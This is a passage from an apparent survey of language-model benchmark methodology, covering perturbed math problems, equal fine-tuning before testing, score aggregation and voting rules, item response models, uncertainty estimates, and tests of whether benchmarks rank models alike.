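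Irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops. In one problem, five of the kiwis a man picked were smaller than average, and o1-mini subtracted them from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such errors as a sign that models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The table only partly supports this view. o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering, did about as well with two extra relevant clauses as with none. It still lost many points when the extra clauses were irrelevant, but this may be because it tended to assume that every number in a school problem matters.

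Researchers still use the templates. *LPDS* (2026), which makes problems harder without changing their logic, extends the lists of names and objects so the program can generate more versions. Models tend to keep their rankings when questions are altered. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* finds that open models rank consistently on GSM8K and on GSM-Plus-mini, another set of altered GSM8K questions. The original questions can therefore rank those models reasonably well even if some scores are too high.

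### The same practice for every model

New and altered questions can show whether a model relies on having seen particular questions, but not whether some models have had more practice at the task than others, because practice also helps with new questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, suggest giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They compare this to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not ban and which became a normal way for athletes to prepare.

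Their main experiment used 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and answers to pretraining data. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

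A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C the amount of pretraining computation and r the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, accuracy stays at the guessing level, and above it accuracy rises at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

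Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead became small and statistically insignificant. Models pretrained with more computation still scored higher after this fine-tuning.

Leaked test items would not easily explain this pattern, because almost all the models, old and new, came out after both benchmarks. A change of format provides stronger evidence. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way, but they had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. The lead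 on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options. Newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily more knowledgeable.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned some of the older models and compared them with the same models without fine-tuning. This produced a gap similar to the one between old and new models, and further practice for both groups removed it. The experiment shows that practice could have caused the original gap, but not that it was the only cause. For GSM8K, practising on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach real mathematical skill, so equal practice could also hide the benefit of better mathematics in a newer model's pretraining.

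Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2 at every level of computation, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. The average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56 models and 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one model moved 21 places on GSM8K. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

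### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call it emergence when small models score no better than chance and larger ones improve sharply, as on some BIG-bench tasks. Emergence matters for forecasting because a developer who sees only the small models' scores has no warning of the jump.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models repeatedly while fine-tuning them. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 fine-tuning examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a threshold about 17 times lower and roughly the scale of a 410-million-parameter model. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after it.

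The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities. This counts against an earlier explanation that emergence results from measuring accuracy, which gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the right choice. The jump became smoother when the researchers removed the lettered options. Much of it may therefore reflect the point at which a model learns the multiple-choice format, although the smallest models stayed near chance even after practice.

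### Later tests of equal practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples from each benchmark's training set. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. The choice of benchmarks may have raised these figures, since the team had excluded six for problems during fine-tuning, such as many models failing to improve. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the largest models.

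The choice of fine-tuning examples can also affect a model's accuracy. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, from a different research group, reports that a small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The paper proposes a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question with reinforcement learning. It then answers each of the benchmark's other questions several times and receives a reward when an answer matches its most common answer to that question.

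Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning initially led the original model by an average of about 27 points. After the models practised on the test questions, the lead almost vanished. Because the practice supplied only one correct answer, the original model must already have been able to solve many of the problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage, so not all fine-tuning gains were due to familiarity. On MATH500, models did almost as well on a half of the questions that they had not practised on.

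Equal practice is most useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the chosen model. Someone who will use the model unchanged needs the unadjusted score, because the model's familiarity with the task is part of the performance they will get.

Fine-tuning every model equally before testing might also give developers less reason to train for particular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 paper, treats a leaderboard as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer could gain by changing course alone. With equal fine-tuning, and under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality. Running such a leaderboard would require permission to fine-tune every model, which many commercial developers do not give.

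## Combining many task scores into one

After deciding which scores to trust, an evaluator has to combine them into one number or ranking, which requires choosing a weight and a scale for each task. Most suites simply average the raw task scores.

### What SuperGLUE's average hides

The best baseline at SuperGLUE's release, BERT++, scored 71.5. To reproduce this figure, first average the two metrics on the three tasks that have two. MultiRC's scores of 70.0 and 24.1 become 47.05, for example. Then average the eight tasks, here in the order BoolQ, CB, COPA, MultiRC, ReCoRD, RTE, WiC and WSC:

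(79.0 + 87.55 + 73.8 + 47.05 + 71.65 + 79.0 + 69.5 + 64.3) / 8 = 71.5

Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. CB, with 250 test items, therefore counts for an eighth of the overall score, the same as ReCoRD, with 10,000. BERT++'s two MultiRC scores differ by 46 points because one metric scores each candidate answer and the other requires every answer to a question to be right. If only the more lenient metric counted, BERT++'s overall score would rise by almost three points.

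The average also hides complete failure on a task. BERT++ scores 64.3 on WSC, the Winograd pronoun task, which is lower than the 65.1 a system would get by always giving the most common answer, yet this score adds eight points to the average.

### How the scale can reverse an order

A common remedy is to correct each score for chance, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did. For a score s and a chance level c,

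rescaled score = 100 · (s − c) / (100 − c)

When each task is rescaled so that always giving the most common answer scores 0 and a perfect score remains 100, BERT++ scores −2 on WSC. Its average over the eight tasks falls from 71.5 to 43.6, while the human average falls from 89.8 to 81.7. BERT++'s average is therefore 80% of the human average on the original scale but 53% on the rescaled one.

Rescaling can also change which system has the higher average. Suppose that system X scores 80 and 60 on two tasks, and system Y scores 92 and 50. Y has the higher average, 71 to 70. If chance performance is 0 on the first task and 50 on the second, X's rescaled scores are 80 and 20, and Y's are 92 and 0. X then has the higher average, 50 to 46.

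| Rule | X | Y | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70 | 71 | A point is worth the same on every task |
| Chance-corrected average | 50 | 46 | Going from chance to perfect is worth the same on every task |
| Geometric mean | 69.3 | 67.8 | The same percentage improvement is worth the same on every task |
| Harmonic mean | 68.6 | 64.8 | Improving a weak score matters more than improving a strong one |
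| Counting tasks won | 1 | 1 | The size of a lead does not matter |

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) suggest using the geometric mean because a plain average gives more influence to tasks with more headroom, where scores can differ more. BIG-Bench Extra Hard reports the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores.

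When tasks are weighted equally, the weight of each skill also depends on what counts as a separate task. Inference, for example, makes up four ninths of GLUE's average. Dehghani and colleagues mention averaging within groups of similar tasks first, which would stop a suite's builders from giving a skill more weight by including more datasets for it. But somebody has to define the groups, and the experiments with held-out task families showed how debatable such groupings can be.

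None of these rules suits every purpose. A buyer who needs both tasks done should probably prefer X, since Y scores no better than chance on the second. A buyer who needs only the first should ignore the average and choose Y.

### Letting tasks vote

Some evaluators avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the systems on each task. They treat each task's ranking as a ballot. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with three invented systems and six tasks. Higher scores are better, and on each task the best system gets three points, the second gets two and the last gets one.

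| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

C ranks first by score, while A ranks first by points. C's higher score comes from Task 3, where it leads A by 5. A leads C by 1.49 on the other five tasks combined.

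Giving points for ranks is called the Borda count. Colombo and colleagues use it as a quick approximation to the Kemeny consensus, which chooses the order that disagrees least with the tasks. An order's disagreement is the number of pairs of systems that each task ranks the other way, added up over all tasks. The example has three pairs and six tasks, which makes 18 comparisons. The order ABC disagrees with seven of them, the fewest of any order, and CBA disagrees with 11, the most. With 20 systems there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so an exact search is usually impractical.

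One advantage of the Kemeny consensus is that it always ranks a system first if that system beats each rival on most tasks. The Borda count doesn't guarantee this.

On real leaderboards, ranking systems by Borda count instead of average score made only a moderate difference. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for 24 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 for 15 on XTREME, a multilingual suite. Each leaderboard had the same top system under both rules. Lower positions changed more. For example, XTREME's third-best system by average was sixth by Borda count.

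Colombo and colleagues also report that the Borda ranking changes less when they remove tasks at random. They compared each method's ranking on some of the tasks with its own ranking on all of them, so this is evidence of stability, not accuracy. They also ran a simulation with 20 tasks and a known true order, which they reversed on some of the tasks. Reversing two to five tasks made the ranking by average score badly wrong, while the most robust of their voting methods did not go badly wrong until 10 or 11 were reversed. But the reversed tasks had at least as wide a spread of scores as the others, which gave them extra influence on the average.

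Voting also discards the size of each lead. A lead of 0.1 points on a task counts as much as a lead of 40, so differences due to chance can decide the result. Dehghani and colleagues describe a compromise in which systems tie on a task if their accuracies fall in the same one-point band.

### Why varied suites give fragile rankings

HELM ranked models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. If there are no ties or missing scores, this gives the same order as the Borda count, which gives a model in place r among m models m − r points on each task, one for each model it beat. Under either rule, adding a new model can change the order of the old ones.

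Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, and then add a fourth, D.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B have ten wins each and C has seven. A beats D on six tasks and B beats D on all nine, so A now has 16 wins and B has 19. B now leads, although the order of A and B has not changed on any task.

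The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids this problem without creating another. In Zhang and Hardt's version, a suite with at least three tasks and three models cannot meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking whatever order each task puts the models in.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the suite.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
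- No single task always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages, since adding a new model leaves the old models' averages unchanged. But averages are sensitive to the size of the gaps between models on each task. Zhang and Hardt tested this by calculating what would happen if random labels replaced some of a task's correct ones. The noise leaves the order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks every gap by the same proportion, which in effect lowers the task's weight in the average.

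In the example with X and Y, Y leads by 12 points on the first task and X leads by 10 on the second. Y has the higher weighted average as long as the first task has more than 45% of the weight, so a little noise in the first task would put X ahead. If Y had led on both tasks, noise could not have reversed the order. A more diverse suite, whose tasks rank models more differently, therefore tends to have a less stable overall ranking.

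Zhang and Hardt measure diversity as one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance. For m models and n tasks, with Rᵢ as the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ as the average of these sums,

diversity = 1 − 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [n²(m³ − m)]

Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the systems in the same order, and close to 1 if the orders are random. In Colombo and colleagues' example, the rank sums are 13, 12 and 11, so diversity is 1 − 24/864, or 0.97.

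Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by searching for the combination of noise levels that changed a suite's ranking most. The table shows three of their results. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, they used an earlier version with six other tasks and included only its top 100 models.

| Suite | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that change order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
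| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Across the suites that rank by average, diversity correlated with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96. This figure seems to include two artificial suites, one made of a single task copied 100 times and one with random scores, which would raise the correlation. For suites that rank by win rate, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models instead of noise, and the correlation was 0.61.

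These are worst cases. The search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task, and many evaluators would not call that an irrelevant change. But even when at least half of each task's labels stayed correct, noise could reverse the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model by 45 places. The top 100 of several thousand models probably had very similar averages, which would make their order especially easy to change.

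Removing tasks has similar effects. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 55 models on every possible set of four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and nearly 60 different versions of the top three. Most of the models were variants of the transformer architecture, so many of the differences between them may have been small. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that read long inputs, leaving out a single task could also change the winner.

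An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks and weights by recalculating it with each task left out, or with other reasonable weights. If the same system comes first every time, that choice hardly matters. If the winner changes, the evaluator has to decide which tasks matter for the intended use.

### Models tested on different benchmarks

Averages and votes work best when every model has a score on every test, but scores collected over long periods are rarely that complete. Developers stop using old benchmarks once models saturate them, and nobody runs old models on all the new ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the rest at Google DeepMind, which funded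 the work.

Their method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark:

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ, called a sigmoid, turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

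Models evaluated on several benchmarks make it possible to compare benchmarks that have no models in common. Suppose an old model has scores only on an easy test and a medium one, and a new model only on the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the models are, which helps to estimate how much harder the hard test is than the easy one.

The equation alone doesn't fix the scale, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense based on pronouns, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is

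σ(1 · (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 0.83, or 83%

GPT-5, the most capable model in the data with a capability of 2.65, has a predicted score of 93%. On a test this easy, a large difference in capability produces a modest difference in scores.

The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. A simpler version, with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, fits equally well. The capability estimates also predict a measure from outside the data, METR's "time horizon", which is based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, R² was 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

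Some of the method's errors depend on which company made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the method predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks with images.

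A method that gives each model a single capability score cannot represent one model being better at code and another at images. It still ranks one above the other overall. Ho and colleagues assumed a single dimension of capability for simplicity, and a good fit does not prove that there is only one.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the combined score. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately roughly doubles its weight. The newest benchmarks are hard to rate for difficulty because nearly all models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty.

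Epoch AI now publishes a version with 41 benchmarks, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very good in their own field. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's predicted score is 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 140 has predicted scores of 39% and 25%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply.

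The index also gives a range of plausible values for each model and, as Epoch AI explains, accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others. The ranges describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because their values are fixed to set the scale.

### Item response models

Epoch's equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its original form, the theory deals with single questions. The probability that person or model j answers question i correctly is

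P = σ(aᵢ · (θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. The Rasch model is the special case in which a is the same for every question. In this form, splitting a benchmark in two changes nothing, because the questions stay the same. But the evaluator needs every model's answer to every question, and many developers publish only averages. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores so that they could include more benchmarks.

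### How uncertain is a suite score?

The simplest margin of error treats the test items as independent draws from a larger pool. A task with accuracy p on n items then has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For the average of T tasks,

standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_T²) / T

If all of SuperGLUE's metrics are treated as accuracies, BERT++'s score of 71.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. WSC contributes the most noise, nearly half of the variance, because it has the fewest test items (146) but the same weight as every other task.

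This calculation is too optimistic if items resemble one another. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions in groups of five, each group about one passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. If the results within a group have a correlation of 0.25, the test is only as informative as

1,000 / (1 + 4 · 0.25) = 500

independent questions. At 50% accuracy, the margin grows from 3.1 to 4.4 points.

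*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested for dependence between items in four benchmarks, including ANLI and HellaSwag. The researchers recorded which items each model got right, then shuffled each model's results across the items, which kept its accuracy the same but broke any connection between items. Models' results on different items were more alike in the real data than in the shuffled data. But the test cannot show that items are near-duplicates, because shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. Any benchmark with some easy and some hard items would probably give a similar result.

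Their reweighting experiment bears more directly on rankings. They grouped items on which models had similar results, then counted only one typical item from each group or gave unusual items more weight. Across several such schemes, scores shifted by up to 10% and models moved by up to five places on benchmarks with at most 14 models. The formula's margin of error doesn't cover these shifts, because it assumes that the benchmark's mix of items is the one the evaluator cares about.

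Results can also differ when the same model attempts the same items again. Agents vary especially, since one early choice can change everything that follows. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, studied this on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The usual binomial calculation treats each attempt at a task as a coin toss with a fixed chance of success. Buran and Čadek started from a Rasch model and let that chance vary, with a parameter κ for how closely it stays to the value predicted from ability and difficulty. For n attempts with an average success rate of p, the variance of the number of successes becomes

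n · p(1 − p) · (κ + n)/(κ + 1)

When κ is very large, the last factor is close to 1 and the variance is close to the binomial variance. With κ = 2 and four attempts, the factor is 2, so the variance is twice the binomial variance.

The extended model fitted both benchmarks much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. An evaluator who runs each agent once may therefore get the order roughly right but be too confident that the leader is better than the runner-up.

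## Checking whether benchmarks rank systems alike

If two benchmarks rank systems in nearly the same order, an evaluator who only wants to know which system is better can run the one that needs fewer resources. Researchers also support new benchmarks by showing that they rank models much as an established one does. But a high correlation is easier to get than it seems, and it has several possible causes.

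### Concurrence

Liu and colleagues call this kind of agreement concurrence, and they define it for modelling approaches. They train and test an approach a on the data of one benchmark, which gives a score P₁(a), then start again with the data of a second benchmark, which gives P₂(a). After repeating this for a whole set of approaches,

concurrence = correlation between P₁ and P₂

The study compared 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020 on 32 question-answering benchmarks, with six training settings for each pairing of approach and benchmark, or 3,840 runs in total. Half of the approaches used pretrained models such as BERT. The score was the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

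People wrote the questions in six of the benchmarks. The table gives Kendall's tau for each pair.

| | NewsQA | Natural Questions | DROP | HotpotQA | QAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| NewsQA | | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | | | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DROP | | | | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | | | | | 0.89 |

A tau of 0.94 means that SQuAD and QAMR order roughly six of the 190 pairs of approaches differently. For Natural Questions and DROP, at 0.69, the number is roughly 29. The agreement is notable because the questions differ so much in how they were produced and what they require. SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them, NewsQA's had only a bullet-point summary, and Natural Questions uses real search queries. DROP requires arithmetic, and HotpotQA requires combining several facts.

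These results are consistent with the large score losses in the cross-dataset experiments, because Liu and colleagues retrain each approach for every benchmark and never test a trained system on a different one. Talmor and Berant's SQuAD-trained system did badly on HotpotQA, yet the two benchmarks have a concurrence of 0.92. Someone could therefore rely on either benchmark to choose an architecture, but not to choose a trained system to buy.

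A smaller training set can also be enough to compare approaches. Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 examples to 20,000 and kept the test data unchanged. Rankings on the reduced version had a tau of 0.94 with those on the full version and 0.89 with those on NewsQA. With 1,000 examples, both figures fell to 0.77.

Some automatically made benchmarks also ranked systems much as SQuAD did. On the Children's Book Test, where a system fills in a word missing from a story, tau was 0.85 for common nouns and 0.88 for names. For ReCoRD, one of SuperGLUE's datasets, it was only 0.79. To make the dataset harder, its builders had removed every question that SAN, a strong model without pretraining, answered correctly. As a result, systems weaker than SAN did badly on the remaining questions, and their order no longer matched SQuAD's.

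The agreement did not hold for bAbI, a set of tasks that each test one skill using program-generated short stories about a simulated world. With 900 training examples per task, most approaches scored either nearly 100% or close to chance, so there was hardly any ranking to compare. With 9,000 examples, nearly all of them succeeded on almost every task.

Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark in which each passage was 150 random words and each question was a garbled copy of the words around a missing one. Approaches without pretraining ranked much as they did on SQuAD, apparently because both benchmarks reward matching similar words in the question and the passage. Pretraining did not help on the random passages, so the agreement disappeared once pretrained approaches were included. A second artificial benchmark, made of database facts with varied names for people and relations, agreed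 with SQuAD for both kinds of approach. Two otherwise very different benchmarks can therefore have high concurrence because the same skill helps on both.

### Do rankings carry over when scores do not?

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who worked on the equal-practice experiments, argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets.

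The best evidence that benchmarks rank systems alike comes from image classification, where the photo collection ImageNet was the central benchmark of the 2010s. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of the same size from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could. They then trained the main architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the size of each improvement over earlier architectures correlated strongly between the two datasets. They got the same order when they fine-tuned models instead.

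Trained image classifiers can also keep their ranking on new data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected images. On one version of the new test set, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place, even though adjacent models in the original ranking were at most 0.4 points apart. The new images were meant to resemble the old ones, so this was a much milder change than ImageNot.

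In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish two conclusions that these experiments bear on. The first, that a model will do as well on fresh data of the same kind, follows from ordinary sampling assumptions. The second, that success on ImageNet extends to other image-classification problems, needs separate evidence. ImageNot provides some, at least for comparing approaches. But it compares landmark architectures from different years, which probably differed a lot in quality, and large differences are more likely than small ones to persist on a new dataset.

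Hardt expects rankings of language models to agree less across benchmarks, because the models have had different amounts of training relevant to each test and because multi-task suites produce unstable rankings. Zhang and colleagues found that language model rankings agree only moderately across benchmarks unless every model first gets the same relevant training. Rank transfer should therefore be checked for the models at hand rather than assumed.

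### How to run an agreement test

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) used results from early 2024 for more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models to study how researchers check whether benchmarks rank models alike. Researchers pick an established benchmark as the reference, collect models with scores on both benchmarks, compute a correlation and decide whether it is high. Their choices at each step can change the answer.

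Agreement depends on the reference benchmark, even among benchmarks with similar aims. AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Arena, the leaderboard based on people's preferences, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Because a researcher could report either figure, Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining all suitable references into one by averaging each model's win rate over them.

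The number of models matters because a few models can line up by luck. If two benchmarks are unrelated and there are no ties, the standard deviation of tau for n models is

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

which is 0.41 for five models, 0.25 for ten and 0.16 for 20. Even related benchmarks give erratic results with few models. Between Arena and MT-Bench, Perlitz and colleagues got values of tau from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models they included. They recommend at least ten models, chosen at random.

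Correlations based on a small sample of models can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well models recognise harmless agent behaviour as harmless with how well they refuse to carry out harmful tasks. The Spearman correlation between the two was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

A threshold for high agreement also has to be chosen for the correlation coefficient being used. Across pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's r was roughly 0.86 · tau + 0.21, where tau is Kendall's tau. A tau of 0.70 thus corresponds to an r of about 0.81, so with a threshold of 0.8, the same pair of benchmarks would count as in high agreement by r but not by tau.

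One test compares the new benchmark's correlation with a reference to the correlations that other benchmarks achieve with the same reference, rather than to a fixed threshold. The new benchmark passes unless its correlation is more than one standard deviation below their average. This accounts for the choice of models and correlation coefficient, but the rule is lenient. If the correlations are normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks pass even if the typical agreement is weak. The test can identify an outlier, but passing it does not mean that two benchmarks are interchangeable.

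Applying all the recommendations together reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. This makes agreement tests more repeatable but does not necessarily make their conclusions correct.

### Why a wide range of models produces agreement

Children's scores in spelling and arithmetic correlate strongly across a whole school, because older children are better at both. The correlation is much weaker within one class. Similarly, scores on two benchmarks tend to correlate strongly when a tester compares tiny language models with huge ones, because the huge models are better at both.

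Suppose that a model's score on each of two benchmarks is its general level plus a part specific to that benchmark, and that the two specific parts have nothing to do with each other. Let G be the standard deviation of the general level across models, and S the standard deviation of each specific part. The correlation between the benchmarks is then

r = G² / (G² + S²)

With S at 5 points, the same benchmarks give r = 0.94 for a varied group of models with G at 20, and 0.50 for a group of similar models with G at 5. For the leading few models, with G at 2, r might be 0.14.

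Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern in real results. For any number of models, benchmarks agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models drawn from the whole range, and the difference grew as the groups got smaller. They report that benchmarks almost never agree about the top three. Their advice to sample models at random from the full range therefore makes measured agreement steadier but also higher. To compensate, they suggest also reporting agreement within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

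The same suspicion applies to the 20 approaches that Liu and colleagues tested. On SQuAD, the ten without pretraining scored between 64.9 and 73.0, and the ten with pretraining scored between 81.5 and 89.1. Of the 190 pairs, 100 contain one approach from each group. If two benchmarks both ranked every pretrained approach above all the others, but ordered the approaches within each group at random, tau would still average 100/190, or 0.53. The values in the table are well above that, and Liu and colleagues also found high concurrence within each group, so the gap between the groups does not fully explain the agreement.

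When systems' scores fall in a narrow range, real agreement between benchmarks can be hard to see. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers and measured how well their verdicts matched reference labels, corrected for chance. On MT-Bench, all 21 scored between 0.38 and 0.51, and models adjacent in the ranking were less than 0.01 apart on average. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

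The Spearman correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.5. Part of the disagreement must come from the tiny gaps between judges on MT-Bench, where a change of 0.02 could move a judge by several places. But Llama was far behind the leaders on JudgeBench, which would matter to anyone who needed a judge of correctness.

### Benchmark² and its consistency score

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, turned agreement into a grade for benchmarks. They sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding, with five in each domain. A benchmark's consistency score is its average tau with the others in its domain:

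consistency = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of benchmarks in the domain. They count a score above 0.7 as high and one below 0.4 as low.

Eleven of the 15 benchmarks scored above 0.7, and only AIME 2024 (0.52) and MMLU-Pro (0.65) scored below it. The models' range of sizes makes this result less reassuring. The 11 models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and even unrelated tests would probably agree to some extent across that range.

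AIME has only 30 questions, too few to rank similar models reliably, so its low figure doesn't necessarily mean that it measures something odd. It still got the highest overall quality grade, 0.79. The grade is also higher for benchmarks on which models' scores differ widely and on which small models seldom solve problems that larger models of the same family get wrong.

The knowledge domain includes tests of instruction following (IFEval), emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench) and graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), which seem to be different abilities. The tests' consistency scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.79, so either these abilities go together in language models or the models' scores on the tests mostly reflect how strong each model is in general. Qian and colleagues average only over benchmarks in the same domain, so their consistency score cannot show whether a benchmark agrees any less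 with benchmarks in other domains.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

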